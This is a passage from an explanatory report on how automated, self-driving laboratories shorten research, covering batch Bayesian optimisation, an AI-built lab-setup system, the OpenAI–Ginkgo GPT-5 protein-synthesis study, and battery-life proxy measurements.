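Seven steady-state experiments would take 84 minutes if each needed three residence times to settle. A single run with changing conditions covers the same range in about 19 minutes, including the initial wait, and records about 320 sets of spectra. The method saves time by measuring liquid that the laboratory previously threw away while waiting for the reactor to settle, not by speeding up the reaction.

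Estimates of the gain in data depend on how it is counted. NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports a gain of at least tenfold, with a measurement every half second. Alsaiari calculates that 15 runs with changing conditions would give at least 720 data points, compared with 15 from steady-state experiments, if the laboratory keeps one point every ten seconds. An earlier Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2025) claimed a gain of more than 100-fold.

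These gains are in data points, which provide less information than the same number of separate experiments because two measurements ten seconds apart will be almost identical. Each run also varies only the residence time, while the other five settings (two temperatures and three ratios of ingredients) stay fixed, so 48 points from one run don't show what would happen at a different temperature. The method helps most when the effect of reaction time is an important unknown. NC State reports that the laboratory found the best candidates on its first try after training on such data.

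A-Lab's powders cannot flow past a sensor, but Scientific American reports that the team is installing a furnace that will track reactions as they happen, instead of showing only the ingredients and the final product. If it works, a program could stop heating a sample as soon as the reaction finishes or clearly fails, which would shorten some of the four-hour holds.

### The time before the first experiment

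These timings all exclude the time spent building the laboratory, which is the set-up time S in the time equation. Alsaiari writes that self-driving laboratories are still slow to design and build, partly because there are few standard parts that fit together. A-Lab's team, for example, had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. Much of this work does not carry over to the next problem. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) warns that such platforms can be brittle and too closely tuned to one application.

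Suppose a laboratory takes two years to build and can then finish a campaign in 17 days that would take people 100 days. Each campaign saves 83 days, so the laboratory must run nine to recover the time spent building it. If it needs six months of rebuilding for a new question after every campaign, it never saves time overall. Flexibility can therefore matter more than speed for research that keeps changing direction, while a fast, specialised laboratory suits work that repeats the same procedure many times.

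### Laboratories that build their own procedures

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could do some of the set-up work. The system starts from a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory and whatever control software its instruments already have. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a digital twin (a simulated copy of the laboratory) and to write instructions for the robots. It tries movements in simulation first and then, with a person's approval, on the real equipment.

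In the main demonstration, the system filled the 96 small wells of a plate with ingredients for cadmium sulfide quantum dots. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, then used a robot arm to move the plate, seal it and load it into an optical reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured it every hour. People prepared the stock solutions and approved the plan. The demonstration was a single planned screen, so it tested whether the system could set up an experiment but not whether it could improve a recipe over many rounds.

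The system also worked with an existing flow reactor called RoboChem-Flex. Without access to the reactor's usual control programs, it built a digital twin and a model of the 28 published fluid channels in about 90 minutes. In 12 new tests lasting five to ten minutes each, the calibrated model predicted when liquid would reach the sensors to within 1.4 seconds. The system then ran ten photochemical experiments. An operator had to specify how deep the sampling needle should go, because the cameras could not show this.

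Delicate tasks still required physical trial and error. To load samples into a chemical analyser designed for people, a robot had to open a spring-loaded drawer and place a plate with less than half a millimetre to spare on each side. The system first planned to pull the drawer with magnets, but the magnets separated before it was fully open. The system then worked out how to hook one of the robot's fingers behind the front panel. On another set-up, the system designed and printed a missing vial holder, which a robot arm installed.

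Having the language model reason through each movement was too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved successful procedures as ordinary programs, which run without the model unless something unexpected happens. This moves the reasoning from every round into the set-up, much as a design policy moves the computation for choosing experiments.

Some of the more ambitious results exist only in simulation, including a mobile robot carrying samples between workstations and another taking them by lift to a different floor. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves, or whether stored procedures make the next task quicker. People also had to resolve conflicts between the system's AI agents. Some instruments failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not detect whether a step had worked.

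## Running many experiments at once

Automated laboratories also save time by running experiments side by side. The time equation, T = S + R(c + h + x), includes the number of rounds, R, but not the number of experiments. For example, a plate of 96 reactions takes as long to incubate as a single reaction. However, the results of one experiment cannot be used to choose others in the same batch.

### Ten weeks, five, two or one

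Suppose each test in the phase-change example takes a week. A laboratory that runs one test at a time needs ten tests, and therefore ten weeks, to find the right temperature among 1,024. With more furnaces, it could run B tests at once, spaced evenly across the remaining range. These tests divide the candidates into B + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the phase change. After R rounds, the laboratory can find the right temperature among (B + 1)^R candidates.

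| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time | Information per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks | 1 bit |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 weeks | 0.67 bits |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 weeks | 0.16 bits |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1 week | 0.01 bits |

Each test in a batch yields less information because its result overlaps with the others. Three tests at 300, 400 and 500 °C have eight conceivable patterns of "above" and "below", but only four can occur, since a material that changes phase above 500 °C must also do so above 300 and 400 °C. The three tests therefore yield two bits in total, and a batch of B tests yields log₂(B + 1) bits.

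The number of extra tests needed therefore rises steeply as the work gets shorter. Going from ten weeks to five takes five extra tests, going from five to two takes another 47, and going from two to one takes another 961.

Noise can make batches more attractive. Suppose each test takes a week and is wrong 10% of the time. The best strategy needs about 24 tests, and because each one depends on the results before it, the search takes about 24 weeks. Repeating each of the ten halving tests nine times takes 90 tests, but the nine repeats can run at the same time, so the search takes only ten weeks.

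Extra equipment is most efficient on problems where careful selection of experiments helps least. In a search without structure, such as the one for a single working recipe among 1,024, running experiments in batches adds few tests. Batches of 32 raise the average from about 512 tests to about 528, because the laboratory sometimes finishes a batch that already contains the answer, but the search takes only 16 or 17 rounds on average.

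These timings hold only if a batch takes as long as a single test. Ada's X-ray scan takes 13 minutes per film, so scanning a batch of 31 films would take almost seven hours. This matters because Ada makes each film in minutes, whereas it would hardly matter if each film took a week to make.

### Choosing a batch without duplicates

The candidates with the highest acquisition scores usually make a poor batch, because neighbouring recipes have similar scores. For example, the earlier model of yield at different temperatures has a length scale of 20 °C and a single result, 70% at 100 °C. If each temperature in the permitted range of 100 to 170 °C is scored by its predicted yield plus twice its standard deviation, the highest score is 94.7, at 125 °C, and the second highest is at 126 °C. Running both would be almost the same as running one experiment twice.

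In *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012) avoid this by using imagined results. When the kernel is fixed, the standard deviations do not depend on the results, so the program can choose 125 °C, reduce the standard deviations as if that result had arrived, and rescore the candidates with the old predictions. The standard deviation at 126 °C falls from 18 points to less than one, which lowers the score there to 60. The highest score is now at 170 °C, which becomes the second experiment in the batch.

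This procedure makes the program overconfident because it relies on information it does not have yet. Desautels and colleagues compensate by giving uncertainty more weight in the score. Other methods also invent the missing values. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a common version, in which the program optimises the acquisition function repeatedly, each time with imagined outcomes for the experiments it has already picked.

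Imagined results also help when experiments finish at different times. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program uses imagined results for the experiments still running and picks the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) includes pending experiments among the practical complications that the textbook method leaves out.

A second approach lowers the acquisition score near points already in the batch. González, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization*, decide how far the penalty should reach from the steepest slope the response can have:

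r = (M − f)/L

M is the best possible result, f is the result at the chosen point, and L is the steepest slope. If the best possible yield is 90%, the chosen recipe yields 60%, and yield can change by at most 2 points per degree, then the best temperature is at least 15 °C away. None of these quantities is known exactly, so the program estimates M and L from the data and the surrogate model, and multiplies each candidate's score by the probability that the candidate lies outside this radius. This saves computing time because the program doesn't have to update the Gaussian process after each choice.

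The third approach scores the whole batch together. *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (2016) uses joint expected improvement, the average amount by which the best member of the batch would beat the best result so far. Candidate B in the earlier yield example had an expected improvement of 3.8 points. Two near-identical copies of B would still score 3.8 together, while two equally promising candidates with unrelated results would score 6.8.

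Joint scores match the goal most closely but are hard to calculate, because the program has to consider how all the results might vary together. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to draw many possible sets of results from the model and average the best improvement in each. Choosing the batch one experiment at a time can take less computing but does not guarantee the best combination.

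### How few rounds can be enough

Theorists judge these methods by cumulative regret, the sum of how far each experiment falls short of the best possible result. Desautels and colleagues proved that choosing experiments in batches multiplies the usual upper limit on this sum by at most a constant, whatever the batch size, and adds a term for some initial experiments. If the constant is small, a laboratory that runs ten experiments at once needs about a tenth as many rounds as one that runs them singly.

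The proof requires the response to be as smooth as the program assumes and the batch size to grow only slowly with the total number of experiments. The campaign must also begin with a set of experiments chosen without feedback, and larger batches need a larger set. The constant factor depends on the number of settings, D, but not on the batch size. For the smooth kernel in the yield example, it is exp((2D/e)^D), or about 2 for one setting, 9 for two and 47,000 for three. The guarantee therefore means little in practice for a recipe with many ingredients, even if the method works well.

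The batch method worked well in tests with batches of ten. One test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries to search 116 pairs of electrodes for the one that best stimulated a leg muscle. Within 200 experiments, the one-at-a-time method settled on the best pair in 18 of 100 runs, while the batch method did so in about 40. The batch method had to choose its first ten experiments without any results, which made it explore more widely at the start. This suggests that the one-at-a-time method was exploring too little, since a program that has every result so far could have chosen the same experiments as the batch method.

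Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, showed that the number of rounds can be far smaller if the batches grow. For T experiments, their method needs at most this many rounds, with the logarithm rounded up:

rounds ≤ log₂(log₂ T) + 1

For a total of T experiments, the first batch contains about √T, and each later batch contains about √(T × the size of the previous batch), until all T have been run. This takes at most five rounds for 1,000 experiments and six for a million. With T = 1,000, the batches contain 32, 179, 424 and 365 experiments, so four rounds are enough.

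Within each batch, the program repeatedly picks the candidate whose result is most uncertain. When the results arrive, it calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for every candidate, and discards those whose optimistic estimate is below the best pessimistic one. The next batch can be larger because it concentrates on better candidates. Batches of equal size waste more experiments because the program chooses the whole first batch before it has any results.

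Cumulative regret rises if the laboratory can run only a small, fixed number of rounds. For the smooth kernel and 1,000 experiments, it is about 32 with unlimited rounds, 40 with four, 52 with three and 100 with two, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and Scarlett proved that no method with batch sizes fixed in advance can do much better in the worst case.

These results assume that the program uses the right kernel, and "near-optimal" ignores constant factors that could double or triple the length of a real campaign. Cumulative regret also counts every poor experiment as a loss, which isn't quite how most laboratories judge a campaign. This makes sense when the experiments are treatments for patients, but a chemist looking for one good recipe can discard the failures. A large, poorly informed first batch may therefore do less harm in a recipe search than the theory implies.

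### The OpenAI and Ginkgo study

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a search that relied on very large batches. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis. This process makes proteins without living cells, by adding DNA, sugars, salts and other ingredients to the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate). The goal was to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

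GPT-5 designed whole plates, each with 78 recipes in four copies. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design, and Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. There were six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
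| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, many of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a key paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring GPT-5's designs |

Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes for these rounds, slightly more than the sum of the separate counts. For the whole project, they report 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, with almost 150,000 data points. Running 36,000 reactions one at a time, with 20 hours of incubation each, would take 82 years.

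Besides restocking the robots, people wrote the laboratory procedures, prepared the ingredients, and decided which of GPT-5's suggestions to buy. After reading in GPT-5's notes that identical reactions were giving very different results, they found ingredients that were precipitating or too thick to dispense accurately, and changed the stock solutions. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate.

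Before GPT-5 had seen the key paper, by Olsen and colleagues (2025), it proposed several of the cheap ingredients behind that paper's savings, including ribose and potassium phosphate. It also made few outright errors, with serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one of those, a mistake in converting units left every well with only glucose and ribose.

### What the 40% consists of

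Olsen and colleagues held the previous record, at $698 per gram of protein. GPT-5's best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less. Its reactions cost about 23% less per litre and produced 27% more protein.

Most of the saving per litre probably did not come from GPT-5's choices. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of the record recipe. The new recipes cut lysate from 30% to 25% of the mixture and DNA from 8.7 to 5 nanomolar. Smith and colleagues list the lower amounts as standard for all their reactions, so people seem to have set them. GPT-5 chose most of the other ingredients, whose cost per gram of protein fell from $60 to $26.

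The cause of the higher yield is also hard to identify. The biggest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 gained access to software and scientific papers just as people improved the DNA and lysate. Smith and colleagues took the old record's figures from Olsen's paper, so differences between the two laboratories may also have contributed. The winning measurements came from small tubes that people prepared by hand, because reactions in tubes get more oxygen than those in the robots' plates. In a plate, the $422 recipe produced less than a tenth as much protein per litre as in a tube.

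OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one type of reaction mixture. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard gel test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

The study also did not compare GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation or random recipes, so it does not show how much GPT-5's choices mattered. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, credits round-the-clock experiments and many parallel hypotheses rather than superior intelligence. Kelly's company sells laboratory automation, but this explanation fits the numbers. However, Li and Scarlett's theory suggests starting a series of 29,527 experiments with a batch of about 172, not 7,502. A smaller first batch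 might also have revealed the dispensing problems before the laboratory had used so many plates.

### Where the six months went

The six rounds took six months, or about 182 days. The first three took four months and the last three took two, so a round averaged about 40 days at first and 20 days later. The usual incubation was 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round incubated together, the six rounds needed only five days of incubation. Thinking took at most the other 177 days or so, which also included all the handling, preparation and waiting.

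Smith and colleagues do not report how long GPT-5 took to design each round. If it took a full day, design took up six of the project's 182 days, and making it instantaneous would have shortened the project by about 3%. If GPT-5 and the people supervising it spent a full week designing each round, making that step instantaneous would have sped up the project by a factor of only 1.3. A week seems far too long for GPT-5's share of the work, because several copies can design different plates at the same time.

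Preparation and queues probably took much more of the time. To make lysate, people grew bacteria overnight, moved them to a fermenter, then washed, froze and broke open the cells. An outside company produced the DNA. Other projects used the same laboratory, and when it was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for 30 hours. With every ingredient ready and enough equipment to run a whole round at once, six rounds could have taken little more than a week. That would have required far more machines, and people would have had to make their improvements to the materials beforehand.

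### Two million experiments a week

The drug company Recursion runs experiments on an even larger scale. MLOps Community's *The MLOps Behind Recursion’s Foundation Model Phenom-1* puts its capacity at up to 2.2 million experiments a week for up to 50 weeks a year, or up to 110 million a year. Recursion itself now puts the figure at up to 2 million a week.

In each of these experiments, the laboratory exposes cells in one tiny well to a compound or alters them genetically, then photographs them. Recursion's *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* counts 1,500 experiments on a plate, so 2.2 million would fill about 1,470 plates. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers. If switching off a gene and adding a compound change the cells in similar ways, the resulting lists will be similar, which suggests that the compound may act on the same biological process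 as the gene.

At this scale, a laboratory can often test every candidate instead of choosing among them. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and switching off each one in its own well would fill only 14 plates. The laboratory can run all of these tests in a single round, so no experiment has to wait for another's result. Researchers can also reuse the images for questions nobody had thought of when the experiments ran, whereas a campaign that searches for one recipe collects most of its data near that recipe.

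Testing combinations of genes soon exceeds even this capacity. Testing every pair would take about 200 million experiments, or 91 weeks at full capacity, and testing every set of three would take more than 12,000 years. Choosing experiments carefully also matters when each one needs a new molecule, because a chemist has to make the molecule before a robot can test it. Recursion uses computer models to choose which molecules to make, and says this lets it advance drug candidates while making significantly fewer compounds.

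## Replacing slow measurements with early signals and simulations

Running experiments in parallel does not shorten any one of them. Measuring how long a battery lasts requires charging and discharging it until it wears out, which can take months however many other batteries are being tested. A proxy measurement, a quick test that predicts the slow result, can avoid much of that wait and so shorten the physical experiment, x in the time equation.

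### The fast-charging study

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) searched for the ten-minute charging protocol that wears out a small commercial lithium-ion cell most slowly. They measured cycle life, the number of charges and discharges before the cell's capacity falls to 80% of its nominal value. Every protocol charges the cell from empty to 80%, changing the current after each 20%. The experimenter can choose the first three currents, and the ten-minute limit then fixes the fourth. This gave 224 permitted protocols.

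Testing one cell to failure took about 40 days, and the equipment held 48 cells. Identical cells wear out at different times, so a fair comparison needs repeats. Testing every protocol three times would take 672 tests, or 14 rounds of 40 days each, about 560 days in total.

The team instead stopped each test after 100 cycles, or about four days, and predicted when the cell would have failed. Capacity falls slowly for most of a cell's life and then drops quickly, so the most obvious early signal, the capacity lost so far, is a poor predictor of when the cell will fail. One method that extrapolates the capacity curve had a typical error of 756 cycles, compared with 399 for predicting the average life for every cell.

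Voltage is a better signal. As a cell discharges, its voltage falls, and the equipment records how much charge the cell has delivered by the time it reaches each voltage. The program subtracts the cycle 10 record from the cycle 100 record. The more this difference varies across voltages, the shorter the predicted life. A formula of this kind had a typical error of 86 cycles on the same cells. The version used in the search combined five such features and was fitted to 41 cells already run to failure.

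After each round, a Gaussian process used the predicted lives to estimate the life and uncertainty for all 224 protocols. The program then picked the 48 with the highest upper confidence bounds, halving the weight on uncertainty each round. The search finished after four rounds, or 16 days, without testing 117 of the protocols.

The best protocols kept the current nearly constant, whereas most earlier proposals reduced it steadily during charging to stop metallic lithium from building up on the electrode. To check the result, the team ran five cells to failure on each of nine protocols. The search had put 33 of the 36 possible pairs of protocols in the right order. Cells charged with its top three protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for four protocols based on earlier publications.

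### What each part of the method saved

Going from 560 days to 16 is a 35-fold speedup. Early prediction made each test ten times shorter, and choosing which protocols to test reduced the number of tests from 672 to 192, a factor of 3.5. The second factor holds only if the alternative is to test every protocol three times. If one test per protocol were enough, the alternative would take 224 tests, and choosing would reduce that number by a factor of only 1.2.

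Attia and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations based on the nine fully tested protocols, testing one cell at a time. Choosing protocols at random and running every cell to failure took about 7,700 hours to find a protocol as good as the one the full method found in 500. At one hour per cycle, 500 hours is five short tests of 100 cycles, and 7,700 hours is about ten full tests, since the nine protocols lasted about 775 cycles on average. Guided rather than random choice therefore roughly halved the number of tests, and early prediction made each one almost eight times shorter.

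The 16 days exclude the time spent testing the 41 cells used to fit the formula, because that data already existed. A laboratory starting from nothing would need about 40 days to collect it, and the final check took about 40 more. The whole project would take about 96 days instead of 560, which is nearly six times faster. Collecting the training data counts as part of the set-up time S, so later campaigns on similar cells could reuse the data. *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning* (Zhang, Han and Xiong, 2023) avoids fitting a formula by optimising an early feature directly. Establishing that the feature tracks battery life still takes full-length tests.

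### Predicting the life of new designs

The fast-charging study used only one model of cell, but a manufacturer has to compare new materials and designs. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the lives of 123 large cells made by Farasis Energy. The cells covered eight designs and fell into 37 groups, each with one design and one set of test conditions. They counted a cell's life as over when its capacity fell to 90% of its initial value.

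The method has three parts. The "interpreter" fits a physical model to a cell's first 50 cycles to estimate 14 properties (such as how quickly lithium moves through the electrodes) and how much each has changed. The "oracle", trained only on public data from small cylindrical cells, predicts cycle life from these estimates. The "learner" selects which groups to build and test. It uses the oracle's predictions as if they were measured lives to estimate the lives of the remaining groups.

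The learner selected 26 groups, containing 63 cells, for short tests. Its predictions had an average error of 7.1% for those groups and 7.4% for the 11 it left untested. In cycles, the typical error was 56 for the tested groups and 142 for the untested ones, so some of the predictions for untested groups were very inaccurate.

University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days data* (2026) describes the learner's output as a prediction for unbuilt prototypes. But the model behind these predictions takes only the temperature and the charging and discharging rates as inputs. It can extend results to new operating conditions, but it has no information about how a new material differs from an old one.

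Zhang and colleagues report savings of 98% in time and 95% in energy. These are calculations based on assumed equipment, and all 123 cells had already been through full tests. The first two rows below use the paper's assumptions, and the third applies the same arithmetic to a laboratory with room for every cell at once:

| Assumed equipment | Full tests | Short tests on selected cells | Speedup |
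|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cells at once, 2 hours per cycle | 1,333 days | 33 days | 40 |
| 4 groups at once, 1 hour per cycle | 420 days | 14 days | 30 |
| All cells at once, 2 hours per cycle | 83 days | 4.2 days | 20 |

The factor of 20 in every row comes from stopping after 50 cycles instead of 1,000. Testing fewer cells saves additional time only when equipment is scarce. None of these figures includes the time to build the cells.

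Reliable prediction of cycle life is not a solved problem in general. *Battery aging assessment* (Che, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a central challenge, and two of its authors worked on the fast-charging study.

### Choosing between cheap and expensive measurements

Both battery studies fixed the length of the short test in advance. In multi-fidelity optimisation, the program decides each time whether to run a cheap, approximate measurement or an expensive, accurate one. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, describe a version that scores every combination of recipe and measurement:

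score = expected improvement × correlation / relative cost

The expected improvement refers to the accurate result. The correlation is how closely the model expects this measurement to follow the accurate one for that recipe, and the relative cost is its price as a fraction of the accurate measurement's. For candidate B in the earlier yield example, which had an expected improvement of 3.8 points, the choice might look like this:

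| Measurement | Correlation | Relative cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Good quick test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 34.2 |
| Poor quick test | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The program would run the good quick test first. Repeating that test on the same recipe would then add little information, so the test's score would fall, and the program would either move to another recipe or run the accurate test. It would never choose the poor quick test over the accurate one.

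Sabanza-Gil and colleagues tested multi-fidelity search on three existing datasets. In one, the task was to find porous crystals that separate xenon from krypton, and an accurate simulation took 230 minutes while a rough one took 15. Multi-fidelity search reduced the total resources needed to get close to the best result by up to 68% for the crystals, and by up to 59% and 56% in the other two tasks. The less accurate source supplied 60–80% of the measurements.

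Using a poor cheap source can be worse than ignoring it. On two artificial problems, a source that cost half as much as the accurate one and followed it only loosely raised the total cost by at least 7% on one problem and 11% on the other. As a rough guide, the researchers recommend a cheap source only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the accurate one and has an R² above 0.8, meaning that its results explain more than 80% of the variation in the accurate ones. Even a good source lost its advantage on the artificial problems when the search had to match the best result that ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached, rather than come close to it.

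R² is hard to know before a campaign starts. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated it from 100 points measured both ways, but their campaigns allowed only 30 to 50 accurate measurements. A real laboratory would have to estimate R² from a handful of early results, and could easily misjudge whether the less accurate source is worth using.

Hur and Lee propose an agent that makes this decision for each sample in their metal-printing laboratory. It predicts the result of a slow measurement from faster ones, accepts the prediction if the uncertainty is low, and otherwise orders the slow measurement. It can also combine faster sources. For example, an X-ray pattern, the alloy's composition and a calculated phase diagram might together show how much of each crystal phase a sample contains, which would otherwise require slower electron microscopy. Hur and Lee have not yet tested the agent, which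 can work only if its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### Starting from a simulation

The faster source can also be a simulation, which the program can run before any physical test. Gongora, Snapp and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* with a robot that 3D-prints small plastic barrels made of twisted columns and crushes them. The design has four settings: the number of columns, their twist, their radius and their thickness.

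The first goal was resilience, the energy a barrel absorbs while it can still spring back. Standard engineering simulations predicted this well across 600 designs. The program therefore used a Gaussian process to model only the difference between measurement and simulation:

predicted resilience = simulated resilience + predicted difference

If the simulation is good, the difference is small and varies smoothly, so a few tests are enough to learn it. The team ran three physical campaigns with the simulation and three without. After three tests, the designs chosen with the simulation absorbed about 71% more energy. After 30 tests, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The simulation therefore saved about 27 of 30 tests, which the researchers report as a tenfold reduction, but it did not lead to a better final design.

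The second goal was toughness, the total energy a barrel absorbs as it is crushed, including after it starts to fail. The simulation did not cover that later stage. Simulated resilience explained only about 1% of the variation in toughness, and using simulated resilience as a starting prediction gave no speedup in trial runs.

Gongora and colleagues also used the simulation to predict the force at which each barrel starts to give way. Barrels that were too strong always scored badly because the test penalised designs that transmit too much force, so the search excluded them, removing about 9% of the possible designs. The program also divided each measured toughness by the simulated force, which gave a quantity that varied more smoothly and was easier to learn. In simulated campaigns, these changes cut the tests needed to come within 5% of the best design from 66 to 19. The physical campaigns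 gave weaker support. The methods were about equal after 20 tests, and after 60, a barrel from the simulation-assisted search had a 73% chance of being tougher than one from the other search.

### How proxies fail

A proxy can stop working when the samples change. The cells in the fast-charging study's final check had been stored up to 20 months longer than those used to fit the formula. Attia and colleagues found that the formula overestimated the lives of these cells by 145 cycles on average, which they attributed to the extra ageing. The ranking of the protocols still held because the error was similar for all of them. If some protocols had been tested on older cells than others, the same error could have changed the ranking.

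New materials are a harder case because they may fail in ways the old ones did not. The large cells in the Discovery Learning study mostly wore out at an accelerating rate, while the small cells in the training data mostly declined steadily or slowed down. The predictions remained accurate, perhaps because they relied on estimated physical properties rather than the shape of the capacity curve. Relying on those properties would not protect against errors for a material whose failure mechanism is missing from both the training data and the physical model.

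Optimisation adds another problem. The best prediction, like the highest yield in a noisy search, probably owes something to a favourable error. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected advantage of a candidate over the average is:

expected true advantage = R² × predicted advantage

Suppose the true lives of 1,000 protocols have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, and the proxy's errors also have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, so R² is 0.5. On average, the protocol with the longest predicted life will have a prediction about 460 cycles above the mean, but its true life will be only about 230 cycles above the mean.

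The fast-charging results fit this pattern. Among the nine protocols in the final check, the search overestimated the lives of its top three by about 290 cycles on average and those of the other six by about 150. It predicted a life 309 cycles longer for its top-ranked protocol than for one that starts with a much higher current, but the difference in full tests was 20 cycles. Nine protocols are too few to distinguish this selection effect from a formula that overestimates long lives.

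If the usual size of the errors is known, a program can shrink its predictions accordingly. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the proxy misses a failure mechanism in one protocol in 1,000 and overestimates that protocol's life by 1,000 cycles. The chance that a search includes such a case rises from 1% with ten protocols to 63% with 1,000, and if the larger search includes one, it would almost certainly choose it as the winner. Screening more candidates by proxy therefore makes it more important to test the winner in full.

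### The price of checking

The usual safeguard is to run some tests to the end, which brings back part of the waiting that the proxy was meant to remove. In the fast-charging study, the final check took more than twice as long as the search.

Ruling out rare errors takes many full tests. If n randomly chosen tests all agree with the proxy, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 45 cells, that is about 7%. Getting below 1% would take about 300 cells. On the same equipment, that means seven rounds of 40 days, or 280 days, which is half of the 560 days the proxy was meant to save.

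Full tests can run while the search continues. If one cell from each four-day round stayed on test until it failed, these cells would eventually occupy ten of the 48 places. The laboratory would lose about a fifth of its capacity for short tests, but it would keep getting evidence about whether the proxy still worked.

The program can also report how uncertain each prediction is and order a full test when the uncertainty is high, as Hur and Lee suggest. This works only if the uncertainties are calibrated, meaning that 90% ranges contain the true result about 90% of the time. Checking the calibration also requires full tests, and a range calibrated on old materials may be too narrow for new ones.

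The software in the fast-charging study marked a prediction as unreliable if its 95% range was wider than 2,000 cycles. In the final check, it marked one cell's prediction, though that cell then had a reasonable life, and it did not detect that the predictions were too high on average. The formula's typical error was 80 cycles on the data used to develop it but 173 in the final check. Correcting for the average overestimate reduced the error to 96 cycles, but the team could calculate that overestimate only after the cells had failed.

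### When there is no early signal

The amount of information a proxy can provide is limited by how closely it follows the slow result. If both are normally distributed, it provides:

information = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.8 gives about 1.2 bits of information. The R² of 0.013 between simulated resilience and measured toughness gives about 0.01 bits, so no analysis could have made simulated resilience a useful substitute for the crushing test. The force predictions from the same simulation helped because they contained different information.

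Gradual wear often leaves traces that instruments can detect long before failure. The fast-charging study used voltage records from ordinary battery tests, so better analysis was enough to shorten the experiment tenfold. Further analysis may well reveal early signals in other data that laboratories already collect. But if a sample fails because of a hidden pore or a reaction that starts only late in its life, its early measurements may match those from a sample that survives. The laboratory then has to wait or find another measurement, such as a scan that reveals the pore.

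When tests are slow, a model can reduce how many a search needs. UChicago PME, the University of Chicago's school of molecular engineering, describes a search among a million possible battery electrolytes that began with 58 data points. Each data point could take weeks or months to collect. The model suggested electrolytes, and the team tested them in real batteries and fed the results back into the model. The search identified four new solvents that rival the best existing ones.

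## What reported speedups measure

The fast-charging search was 35 times faster than fully testing every protocol but, in simulations, only about 15 times faster than fully testing protocols chosen at random. Every speedup compares two campaigns, so it depends as much on the slower reference campaign as on the method under test.

### Two ratios from one curve

Adesiji and colleagues focus on two ratios that researchers use to compare a search strategy with a reference:

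acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs to reach a target / experiments the tested strategy needs

enhancement factor = best result of the tested strategy / best result of the reference, after the same number of experiments

Both come from a convergence curve, which shows the best result so far after each experiment. These are points from two invented curves for the yield of a reaction:

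| Experiments | Best yield with an optimiser | Best yield with random search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | 80% | 60% |
| 40 | 88% | 68% |
| 80 | 90% | 75% |
| 160 | 91% | 80% |
| 640 | 92% | 88% |

The optimiser reaches an 80% yield after 20 experiments and random search reaches it after 160, so the acceleration factor for that target is 8. Random search's best yield after 20 experiments is 60%, so the enhancement factor at that point is 80/60, or 1.33. A report could therefore accurately describe the optimiser as eight times faster than random search, or as finding a yield one third higher in the same number of experiments.

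The acceleration factor rises with the target, from 2 at a yield of 60% to 16 at 88%. The enhancement factor peaks early and then shrinks to 1.05 by 640 experiments, because random search keeps improving after the optimiser has little left to gain.

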